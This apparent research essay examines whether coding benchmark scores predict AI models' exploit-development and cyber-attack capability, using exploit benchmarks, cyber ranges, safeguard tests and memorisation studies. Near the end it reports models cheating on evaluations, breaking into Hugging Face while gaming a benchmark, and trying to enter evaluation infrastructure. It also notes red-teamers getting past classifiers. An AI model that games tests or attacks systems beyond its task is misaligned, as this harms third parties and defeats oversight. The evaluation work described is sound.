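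The 15.2% for Opus 4.6 represents 38 trials, probably nearly all partial successes. In an earlier version of the experiment, the model built a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Assuming 300 attempts, the odds ratio for full exploits is close to 400, but this figure means little because one fewer success for Opus 4.6 would have doubled it.

Anthropic later ran more models on the same test. The table combines the results in its reports on Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, two later models, with all safeguards switched off. Mythos Preview's scores differ slightly from those above because they come from a newer run.

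| Model | Working exploit | At least register control |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 8.8% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.2% | 35.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 68.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 70.8% | 86.8% |
| Opus 5 | 52.4% | 87.2% |
| Mythos 5 | 88.4% | 90.0% |

Between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, the odds ratio is 3 if register control counts as success and 25 if only a working exploit does. The coding benchmarks gave an odds ratio of about 3 for Mythos Preview against Opus 4.6. Counting register control, as the right-hand column does, can therefore make coding scores look like they track cyber skill, while counting only working exploits can make the increase in cyber skill look sudden. Working exploits matter more for judging danger.

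### Why the gain was so large

Part of the explanation is that an exploit requires many steps in a row. In a hypothetical example, an old model succeeds at each step 80% of the time and a new one 92.3% of the time, which is an odds ratio of 3 per step. If every step must succeed and the steps are independent, the chance of completing the exploit is the success rate per step raised to the number of steps.

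| Steps | Old model | New model | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 92.3% | 3 |
| 5 | 33% | 67% | 4 |
| 10 | 11% | 45% | 7 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 20% | 22 |

An ordinary improvement in the success rate at each step produces a large improvement over the whole chain. This holds less strictly in real attacks, because a model can retry a failed step, and it may fail a hard step every time. Still, ExploitBench shows the same pattern. Anthropic reports that, when the harness urged the models to keep trying, Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56 of the benchmark's 16 capabilities per attempt and Opus 5 averaged 10.14. Opus 5's average was less than twice as high, but it produced 99 complete exploits over all attempts, compared with two for Opus 4.8.

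The same thing happened when Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the lowest tier in 150 to 175 cases and the next tier in about 100. Mythos Preview had 595 crashes on those two tiers, two to four times as many, depending on whether the earlier models' counts for the two tiers overlap. Mythos Preview also reached the top tier, where the attacker takes over the program's flow of control, on ten fully patched targets, while neither older model got past the third tier.

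The design of the Firefox test also makes jumps in score more likely. Each trial starts from a different crash category, but the model may use any crash in the set, and almost every successful run by Mythos Preview ended up with the same two bugs. The 250 trials therefore amount to far fewer than 250 separate challenges. A model that learns to exploit one of these bugs reliably can go from almost no successes to a majority in one step.

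Anthropic also ran a version of the test without the two best bugs. Mythos Preview still did best, so those bugs do not fully explain its lead. Over both versions, it turned four distinct bugs into code execution, while Opus 4.6 did so with one, and unreliably. Sonnet 4.6 did better without the two best bugs. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggested that Sonnet had recognised them as promising and spent its effort on them without success, and that it explored the other crashes more thoroughly once they were removed.

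The choice of test matters too, because a test on which the older model scores near zero leaves the most room for a jump. Anthropic turned the Firefox experiment into a benchmark after seeing that Opus 4.6 almost always failed it, so Anthropic already knew the older model would score low. Cheng and colleagues explain that when Mythos Preview appeared, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure it. The jump may still be real, but the Firefox test is not a random sample of cyber tasks.

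Saturation has the opposite effect and can hide a gain, as on Cybench. The gain on SWE-bench Verified is harder to interpret because some of the problems are faulty. *How good is Mythos?* (2026), an essay on the blog Point Estimate, notes that the faulty problems OpenAI found make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model working without luck or memory might score at most 83.6%. Opus 4.6 scored just under this limit, but Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of the faulty problems to reach 93.9%. Much of the odds ratio of 3.7 between the two models therefore comes from problems that may not measure coding skill.

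Scores measured in dollars can also change sharply. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 smart contracts that attackers had exploited since the start of 2026. In simulation, Mythos Preview could take $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model, mainly because it was the only model to exploit every contract. The contracts varied so much in value that one or two extra successes could change the total by millions.

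### Equal scores on one test, unequal exploits

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on Terminal-Bench (82.0% and 82.7%) and on CyberGym (83.1% and 81.8%). *How good is Mythos?* pooled the cyber tests available about four weeks after Mythos Preview's announcement. It estimated that Mythos Preview was 0.75 months ahead of the earlier trend and that GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead, and concluded that neither was a large jump.

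That was a reasonable reading of the tests it used, but none of them required a complete exploit against real software, and one, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, is about detecting intruders. In the ExploitBench results that followed later in May, Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code through 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model on the leaderboard, which included GPT-5.5, did this for more than two flaws, and the one that managed two needed a proprietary harness. The later Cyber-ECI estimate of a seven-month lead draws heavily on such exploit tests.

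A near tie on a terminal benchmark therefore did not predict this pair's large gap in exploit development. SWE-bench Pro, a different coding benchmark, would have been a better guide. The essay puts Mythos Preview about three months ahead of the trend there, its best result on any test the essay treats as sound, though it says memorisation may have helped.

Two models can also be about equal on one measure of cyber skill and differ on another. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5 on about 830 entry points into open-source software, where a model must find a flaw in a fully patched program and then exploit it as far as it can. Opus 5 scored on 79.4% of the targets and Mythos 5 on 80%, but Mythos 5 reached the top grade on 13 targets and Opus 5 on only four.

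Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as the other model at finding vulnerabilities but weaker at developing exploits, and cites the Firefox results as further support. Those results support only the claim about exploits, because the test gives the model the crashes at the start. A similar rate of partial success therefore shows similar skill at getting some control from a known bug. The open-source test is better evidence about discovery, and the two models perform similarly on it.

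A single coding score could match both models' results on discovery or on exploits, but not on both, when the two skills diverge like this.

### Training a model towards code or away from cyber skill

Developers can also deliberately separate coding skill from cyber skill. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 to the general public. Anthropic described it as a notable improvement on Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering, and said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities.

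From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the coding score rose as usual, but the cyber score barely changed. Opus 4.7 reached 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified, an odds ratio of 1.7 over Opus 4.6. On CyberGym it scored 73.1%, against the revised figure of about 74% for Opus 4.6. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the model's technical report, also describes its cyber skill as similar to its predecessor's.

This conclusion depends on the revised CyberGym score. Compared with the original score of 66.6%, Opus 4.7 would appear to have gained 6.5 points, and the pair would look like another case of both skills improving together.

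On the Firefox test, however, Opus 4.7 achieved at least register control in 35.2% of trials, compared with 15.2% reported for Opus 4.6. The two scores come from different runs, but when Anthropic repeated the test for Mythos Preview, the result changed by only about three percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 20-point difference. Both models still very rarely produced working exploits. If the training did reduce cyber skill, the reduction was uneven across tests.

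How much the training contributed to the flat CyberGym score is also unclear. Anthropic has published no scores for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the intervention, and some upgrades would have left the score flat anyway. The comparison shows that coding scores can rise without a rise in CyberGym scores, but it doesn't establish the cause.

Meta's Code World Model is an example of a model trained with a focus on code. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, it has only 32 billion parameters but competes with larger and proprietary models on software engineering benchmarks. Meta compared it with three open models on cyber tasks. Each model had only a Bash shell and a Python shell. It had ten 15-minute attempts at each challenge and passed if at least one succeeded.

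| Model | Cybench, solved of 40 | Native code exploits, solved of 12 | Practice machines, average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | 10 | 1 | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10 | 2 | 53.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11 | 2 | 41.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7 | 1 | 54.2% |

The practice machines are ten targets from the training platform Hack The Box. None of the models fully broke into any of them, even though Meta described the weaknesses in advance and supplied the answer to any step a model failed. On the native code tasks, where a model has to take over a compiled program, models often failed because they guessed instead of using a debugger.

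These scores are only weak evidence that coding and cyber skills are separate. Qwen3-Coder, also a coding model, has 480 billion parameters, 15 times as many as Code World Model, yet the two solved the same number of Cybench tasks, so Code World Model did rather well for its size. A difference of one native code challenge could easily be chance, and gpt-oss-120b's scores may be too low because some of its answers gave general advice instead of carrying out the attack. The clearest sign that the skills are separate comes from the practice machines, where Llama 4 Maverick, a general model, completed 13 percentage points more of the steps.

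### Patching and exploiting the same flaw

In these comparisons, the coding tasks and the cyber tasks involve different software. *BountyBench* (2025), by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, avoids this by testing repair and attack on the same flaws. It contains 40 vulnerabilities from 25 real software systems, and companies had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485 for reporting each one.

One of the flaws is in Lunary, a platform for AI developers. Its code for deleting a project did not check whether the user making the request was allowed to delete it. In the exploit task, the model receives the report, one user's login details and the ID of another user's project, and must delete that project. In the patch task, it must fix the flaw without breaking anything else. One successful patch added a single condition to the database command. In a third task, detection, the model must find a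 new flaw with little or no information.

| Agent | Patched | Exploited |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI | 90% | 32.5% |
| Claude Code | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Three custom agents | 45–60% | 40–67.5% |

Two of the five agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, are commercial programming tools. The other three are custom agents that ran GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking in a simple harness based on Cybench's. Codex CLI was the best of the five at patching and the worst at exploiting. The best agent at exploiting was a custom one, and it was worse at patching than both commercial tools.

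Repairs being easier than attacks would not explain why the custom agents did about equally well at both. Refusals are a more serious problem for the comparison. Codex CLI refused 11.2% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its strict built-in instructions. It solved 90% of the patch tasks, so it can have refused at most 10% of them, and most refusals probably fell on the offensive tasks. If the three kinds of task were equally common and every refusal fell on an exploit task, Codex CLI would have refused a third of its exploit tasks, which is enough to close the gap with Claude Code.

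Claude Code never refused, however, and still patched 12 more flaws than it exploited. This suggests that an agent built for programming, given the same information about a flaw, can patch it more reliably than exploit it. There were only 40 flaws, so each one changes an agent's score by 2.5 percentage points, and the exact order of the agents is uncertain. The agents are also all old by now. The two tasks don't test finding flaws, at which the agents were much weaker. Together they completed repairs worth $47,821 in bounties and detections worth $5,855.

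### Safeguards

The scores for recent Claude models in this section come from tests in which Anthropic had turned off its safeguards. Most users get the models with safeguards on, including classifiers, separate detectors that block an exchange if it looks like an attack. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8 gives results with and without safeguards.

| Test | Opus 4.7, off | Opus 4.7, on | Opus 4.8, off | Opus 4.8, on |
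|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 73.1% | 7.1% | 78.8% | 1.0% |
| Firefox, any progress | 35.2% | 0% | 68.8% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 is the stronger attacker on both tests with the safeguards off, but the weaker one on CyberGym with them on. An outside tester who used the ordinary public version could conclude that cyber skill had fallen while coding skill rose, even though the lower CyberGym score was due to blocking.

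Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the extreme case, because they are the same model with different safeguards. They should score similarly on an ordinary coding benchmark, but Fable 5 will refuse or block much of the help with an attack that Mythos 5 can give. No coding score could distinguish them, because they have the same skill and differ only in what Anthropic allows. What the model could do for someone with unrestricted access, such as a thief who copied it, is therefore a separate question from what it will do for an ordinary customer.

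Safeguards also restrict some parts of an attack more than others. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic blocks exploit development by default but usually allows searching for vulnerabilities. Security professionals can apply for an exemption. For Opus 5, Anthropic explicitly allows searching for vulnerabilities in source code, which helps defenders, but blocks it in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need it. A model can therefore provide nearly all the help it is capable of on one cyber task and almost none on another, and this can vary between customers.

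A score measured with safeguards on also doesn't account for attempts to get around them. Anthropic asked outside specialists to try this with Opus 5. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the example attack tasks, using prompting that Anthropic does not expect to work widely. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. An automated attacker from Gray Swan also failed, with 150 attempts per task. These results suggest that the safeguards hold against brief efforts, but they are weaker evidence about a well-funded attacker with months to work.

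A strict classifier could also lower a model's score on Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark that includes some security tasks. Those tasks account for part of any correlation between Terminal-Bench and a cyber test, because the two measure some of the same work.

### Harness and budget

Even with safeguards off, a score depends on the harness and limits used as well as the model. For example, a revision of about seven points to the CyberGym score of Opus 4.6 alone cuts the odds ratio between it and Mythos Preview from 2.5 to 1.7. Marking errors can also change results. Before publishing its Cybench results for Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that it had marked some successful answers as failures, and it corrected the scores of older models.

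Some harness changes have little effect on scores. ExploitBench has a plain version and one that urges the model to continue if it stops early. According to Anthropic, the urging raised Opus 4.8 from 5.02 to 5.45 capabilities and Mythos Preview from 9.55 to 9.90, and slightly lowered Sonnet 4.6. These effects are less than a tenth of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, so this setting can't explain that gap.

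A limit can also favour one model over another. ExploitGym's two-hour limit favours faster models, as does Terminal-Bench's time limit. ExploitBench allows 300 turns, but a model that thinks longer in each turn can run out of time before using them all. Anthropic raised the time limit from 5 to 12 hours to prevent this when testing Opus 5. The outside testers of an early version of Mythos Preview found that its results kept improving up to the token limit, so they treated their scores as lower bounds.

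Comparing models at equal spending gives yet another ranking. According to *How good is Mythos?*, GPT-5.5 costs a fourth or a fifth as much per token as Mythos Preview, so an attacker with a fixed amount of money could run it for four or five times as many tokens. GPT-5.5 might then score much higher on tests where the two tie at equal token budgets. The extra tokens would not help with exploits it cannot build at any budget, but it may be the more useful model to an attacker on tasks that mostly reward persistence.

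## Simulated networks and real software

In the exploit tests compared so far, the model attacks one program, usually with the flaw already pointed out. Cyber ranges and tests on ordinary commercial software are closer to a real intrusion, so they better show whether a strong coding model is also a capable attacker. Most of them use few targets and few attempts, which makes their scores noisy.

### The AI Security Institute's ranges

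The UK AI Security Institute has published results for two ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four segments. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from surveying it to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system, but the attacker also has to get through ordinary IT systems. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

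| Model | The Last Ones, completed | The Last Ones, average steps | Cooling Tower, completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | — | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | — | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | — |
| Strongest US models, July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 | — |

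The last two rows come from CAISI (2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

The average number of steps completed seems to follow the coding scores. Opus 4.6 completed half of the steps and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed 69%, an odds ratio of 2.2, close to the 2.4 on Terminal-Bench. But the Mythos Preview scores being compared may come from different checkpoints, because Anthropic's published coding scores are probably for the newer one, which partners received in April. The odds ratio is also only a rough guide because the steps form a chain, whereas benchmark problems are separate.

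GPT-5.5 and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview tied on Terminal-Bench, which makes them useful to compare. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts and the newer checkpoint in six. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this wide would still appear by chance more than a third of the time. The three completions of "Cooling Tower" and the exploit test results make a real difference more likely, but the results on the ranges alone could not establish one. The same caution applies to the improvement between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints.

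Kimi K3's results show that a model can be good at attacking simulated networks without being good at exploit development. It took over the whole simulated network once and got about as far on average as Opus 4.6. On ExploitBench, however, it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models averaged 20. Attacking a weakly defended network probably depends more on shell work and persistence, which coding agents practise constantly, than on the memory manipulation that a browser exploit needs.

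Other open models, whose parameters anyone can download, compared less well with closed models on the range than on short cyber tasks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on "The Last Ones". It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell below Sonnet 4.5 on the range. AISI notes that a model may stall because it lacks the cyber skill for a particular step or because it cannot sustain a long plan. An agentic coding benchmark might give some warning of weak planning, but much less of a missing cyber skill.

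The ranges are easier than real networks because they have no active defenders or defensive tools, and models are not penalised for setting off security alerts. CAISI adds that "The Last Ones" contains an intentional attack path, so the attacker can be sure a way through exists. The institute therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access. However, the token limit makes the scores lower bounds.

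### Attack scenarios and what a zero can hide

Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, built a benchmark called *CyScenarioBench* that includes some of the missing defences. Its scenarios are based on real incidents but set in newly built networks. Monitoring tools respond to the attacker, and simulated employees can become suspicious of a deceptive message. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't have seen them in training. It acknowledges that the scenarios are still artificial and that its measurements of how errors accumulate are coarse.

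The score is the share of runs a model completes in full. Epoch AI collected these results from developers' documents: 36.7% for Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview, 16.6% for Opus 4.8, and 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. Mythos Preview solved 93.9% of SWE-bench Verified and 77.8% of SWE-bench Pro but finished fewer than a third of its attack runs.

The difference in score levels mostly reflects how hard the scenarios are, so the gains from one model to the next are more informative. From Opus 4.8 to Mythos Preview, the odds of success rose by a factor of 2.1 on CyScenarioBench and by a factor of 25 for working exploits on the Firefox test. The large gain in exploit development did not produce a comparable gain in complete operations, perhaps because other parts of an operation were limiting the models.

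Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists both coding and cyber scores for three of its newer models, which allows a direct comparison. Fable and Mythos models with the same version number differ only in their safeguards, so the table combines Fable's coding scores with Mythos's cyber scores. The last column compares version 5.2 with version 5.1.

| Test | Version 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Version 5.2 | Odds ratio |
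|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 32.4% | 45.5% | 49.1% | 2.0 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 56.3% | 62.3% | 69.9% | 1.8 |
| CyScenarioBench | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% | 2.0 |
| CVE Rediscovery | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% | 2.4 |

The proxy works well here, and all four tests rank the models in the same order. Applying the average coding gain to version 5.1's CyScenarioBench score would have given a forecast of about 75% for version 5.2, within about a point of the actual score. The same method would have given a forecast about three points too high for Opus 5.5. The three models are closely related, come from one developer and presumably share much of their training, so the result may not hold for a model that another company trained differently.

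Scores are harder to compare between developers. Epoch AI wrote in June 2026 that Irregular had confirmed that developers' numbers were comparable. Anthropic wrote in a footnote on a later page that each lab's scores are based on unique tasks. Both can be true if Irregular matched the tasks for difficulty, or if it changed the benchmark after June. Until that is clear, the 61% that Anthropic lists for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber can't be ranked confidently against the Claude models' scores.

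The zeros for Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark are even harder to interpret, because a score that counts only complete runs is the same for a model that fails at the last step as for one that fails at the first. Opus 4.6 would have scored zero on "The Last Ones" under this rule, although it completed half of the steps on average. Chance can also produce a zero, since a model that completes a scenario 5% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time.

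A model that scores zero on a simulated network may still be good at the separate parts of an attack. In Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, leading models went from near zero on the hardest single tasks in mid-2025 to about 60% late that year. In longer operations over the same period, they still lost track of the network or failed to change plan when blocked. *RangeFactory* (2026) found a similar pattern across 1,148 automatically generated ranges, where models were substantially better at breaking in than at sustaining an attack through several machines. A developer that saw only a zero could have missed how many of the necessary skills the model already had, and so how quickly its score might rise.

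Averages above zero can also hide large differences between scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's model averaged 28% on CyScenarioBench but solved seven of the 11 scenarios at least once. If each scenario had the same number of attempts, the model succeeded about 44% of the time on those seven and never on the other four. For an attacker who can retry, the number of scenarios the model can solve matters more than its average. Retrying is also cheap, at least in simulation, where a full run on AISI's range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6.

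In Irregular's shorter tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 98% on simulated network attacks and 91% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It averaged only 56% on evading security tools, a skill the coding benchmarks don't test.

### A programming tool against human attackers

RAND, a US research organisation, compared a coding agent with people on the same targets. In an earlier experiment, it gave capture-the-flag challenges to novices and to technically skilled participants, some with a cybersecurity background. Participants had up to eight hours and could use the leading chatbots of August 2025. The researchers found no statistically significant benefit from AI assistance, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

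In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and a person intervened only when processes stopped responding.

The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from better models, because the 2026 models were newer and could also act directly on the target, whereas the chatbots could only advise. In at least one case, an agent also built on progress that a different model had already made against the target, which saved time and money.

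The study shows that an ordinary programming tool with a strong coding model can solve challenges that defeated most people. It doesn't test whether models with better coding scores succeed more often, which would require running weaker coding models in the same tool. Opus 4.6 solved these challenges, but on harder tasks it never finished "The Last Ones" and almost never produced a working Firefox exploit. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that capture-the-flag tasks may be close to saturation and that future tests need defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

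### Finding flaws in real software

Irregular's FrontierCyber suite uses current, off-the-shelf software and devices with their normal defences on. Nobody has planted a flaw or prepared a route to the goal, and the model receives only the goal, which the testers can verify. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the goal in 19 of 197 challenges. In some of these, it found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database server and in current mobile phones. Irregular reported these flaws to the people responsible for the products.

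Irregular judged GPT-5.6 Sol only slightly stronger at attacking than GPT-5.5, which had also found the most severe of these flaws. R&D World gives OpenAI's Terminal-Bench 2.1 results as 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.0 for GPT-5.5. The models therefore differed little on both the coding benchmark and real systems, which is consistent with coding scores being a good proxy for offensive capability. But the benchmark may be too close to saturation to show a gain.

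Epoch AI used public records to track the discovery of serious vulnerabilities, counting those rated High or Critical from 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026, when Mythos Preview became available to partners, and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected further growth because flaws take time to enter the public record.

Much of this rise could have come from spending. Project Glasswing offered partners up to $100 million in credits for running Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme added to the total. A company that searches several times as much code will find more flaws even with the same model. Without a comparison group of organisations that spent the same amount on an older model, the count can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of more searching.

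AISLE, a security startup, claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. If so, those models already had part of the skill. But recognising a flaw after someone has narrowed down where to look is easier than finding it unaided. The claim would be much stronger if the small models had searched the same complete programs and raised few false alarms.

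Curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, was a harder test for Mythos Preview. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and made four false reports, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't find serious flaws wherever it looks. It's weaker evidence that the model is no better than earlier tools, because the earlier scans had removed the flaws that were easiest to find, and few others may have been left.

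The partners' own reports are more favourable. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers but said it found no entirely new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Palo Alto's claim also covers OpenAI's models, and neither report comes from a controlled comparison.

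Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview improves on them mainly by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Its skill at building exploits probably helps with both, because a working exploit shows that the flaw is real. This would explain how a modest gain in finding flaws could still save defenders a lot of work.

These field results can't show whether coding scores predict vulnerability discovery. Testing that would require several models with known coding scores to search the same software on the same budget. The CVE Rediscovery scores in Anthropic's table come closest, but the name suggests that the test uses publicly known flaws, so a good score doesn't necessarily mean that a model would find new ones.

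### The Hugging Face breach

A real intrusion in July 2026 was an unplanned test of these predictions. OpenAI reported on 21 July that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cyber benchmark. The attack used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in the two companies' systems.

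Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), an essay published the next day, argues that the models' ability to do this should not have surprised anyone. Such models had already developed exploits in ExploitBench and ExploitGym, taken over a simulated corporate network in AISI's ranges, and found unknown flaws in real products in FrontierCyber. Many of these results involved chaining several exploits together, as the breach did. The essay concedes that the exact details would have been hard to predict.

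The essay explains the breach a day after it happened, which is easier than forecasting it, and cites no earlier estimate of how likely such a breach was. In the same tests, Irregular also found GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable at carrying out many kinds of operation from start to finish and limited against hardened targets. The earlier evidence therefore suggests that these models could sometimes succeed, but not that they would do so dependably. Occasional success may be enough, because twenty independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, have an 88% chance of at least one success.

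It is less clear how the models fared against people who fought back. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says Hugging Face fended off the attack, though with real effort. The breach shows that the models could get past a real company's defences, but it doesn't establish how well they perform against active defenders, which the undefended ranges don't test.

Epoch AI cites no coding scores in its argument, and such scores would have supported a much weaker expectation. An observer who knew only that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 could reasonably have guessed that it was a better attacker than the models of a year before. That would have justified further testing, which is how Microsoft uses such scores. But the score does not show whether a model can find an unknown flaw in a live system, and the 0.8-point gain over GPT-5.5 gave no sign of a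 new danger. To predict break-ins from a coding score, the observer would have needed cyber results for models with similar scores, and the prediction would then have rested mostly on those results. The unreleased model had no public coding or cyber score.

Neither kind of score measures whether a model will attack a system that nobody asked it to attack. Models' behaviour during tests gave better warnings. Epoch AI mentions a case in which AISI accidentally set a model an impossible challenge and the model tried to get into the evaluation infrastructure instead. AISI reported on 21 July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. According to R&D World, METR found so much cheating in its pre-launch tests of GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not produce a score.

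## Experiments that test whether models remember benchmark answers

The comparisons so far have mostly used coding scores without adjusting for memorised answers, which may have inflated some of them. Researchers' methods for finding memorisation detect different things. A model may recall a fact about a task, such as which file the developers changed, or be able to recite the whole solution. It may also have used something it recalled to pass the test, which is the only one of the three that raises its score.

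Testing whether a model can recite a fix doesn't reliably show whether it passed because of memory. A model that can recite the fix may also be able to work it out from the code, in which case the pass should count. A model that can't recite any of it may still pass because it remembers one function name.

### Questioning models about the tasks

OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had each task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests to guide its questions. Over 15 turns, it could vary the instructions, the question and the opening words of the tested model's answer, which that model then had to continue. After each turn, a judge model noted how much new information about the task the reply contained and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 then adapted its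 next question to what had worked. For each strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and OpenAI reviewed the examples by hand before publishing them.

In one example, GPT-5 prompted Gemini 3 Flash for the description and fix of a task about Django's username check, giving it only the task's identifier. Gemini named the right file and reproduced the change from `^[\w.@+-]+$` to `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`, including the line numbers. The identifier contains only the project's name and a number, so Gemini could not have worked out the fix from it.

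The other two published examples are weaker than OpenAI describes. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 output the exact gold patch for a Django task about skipping a database query when a login has no username. The model produced the exact new condition but put it before the code that looks for a username supplied under another name, such as an email field, whereas the gold patch puts it after. The recited patch would therefore reject those logins.

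Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, almost word for word. This shows that the model remembered Astropy's source code, but it is weaker evidence that it remembered the solution. The gold patch (the benchmark's reference fix) deletes the quoted lines, so they come from the code before the fix, which a model taking the benchmark can read anyway. GPT-5's question had also already revealed what the fix was meant to stop.

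OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. The probe shows that models can recite some solutions, but OpenAI published no count of strong cases, so it's unclear how many. The probe also doesn't show that recall helped a model pass, because the models only answered questions and did not attempt the tasks.

An earlier experiment tested recall of a simpler fact. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models a bug report and the project's name and asked which file needed changing. The best model was right for 76% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. On 245 similar tasks from seven popular projects outside SWE-bench, including NumPy and pandas, the best result was 53%. In another test, they deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to write them again. Up to 35% of five-token sequences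 matched the original code on SWE-bench, compared with at most 18% on other benchmarks.

The 53% is a baseline for how often a model can name the right file in a project that SWE-bench doesn't use. A model may be able to guess the file because bug reports often mention the feature concerned and developers often name files after features. Only the gap of 23 percentage points suggests something specific to SWE-bench, and part of that gap may come from knowing how the projects are organised, as an experienced Django developer would. The file test therefore shows recall of facts about a project, and possibly about particular tasks, but not recall of solutions.

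Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated how common recall is at each level. Human experts split each SWE-bench Verified description into pieces and revealed them to the model round by round, from general to specific. The model could not see the code, the gold patch or the tests. After each round, the experts checked its answer for correct details they had not yet revealed. They recorded whether the model recalled nothing useful, the affected files or functions, the logic of the repair, or the actual patch or tests.

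Each model showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled details of the patch or tests on more than 18% (at least 90 tasks). The 65% includes tasks where a model named only a file or function, which models can often do for projects outside SWE-bench, so it is not the share of memorised solutions. A good programmer could also guess the logic of some repairs from a partial description. The 18% is better evidence of recitation, although a model may be able to work out a very short patch from the hints.

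### Faulty tests as traps

If a test requires an unstated detail, such as the name `get_annotation` in the pylint task, a model that passes may have relied on memory.

OpenAI audited 138 hard SWE-bench Verified problems, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found 59.4% of them faulty. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests enforced details of the original implementation. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description left out. Another 5.1% had other faults. One task, from the mathematics library SymPy, comes from a change that fixed three bugs. The description mentions only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

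GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these, a Django task, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which is not explicit in the task description. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1 or 4.2. It noted that the code it had been given might be older, and decided to add the parameter because hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

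This is direct evidence that GPT-5.2 used recall to pass. It remembered a fact that appears in Django's public release notes and didn't need to recite the patch. A developer who knew the later version of Django would have had the same advantage.

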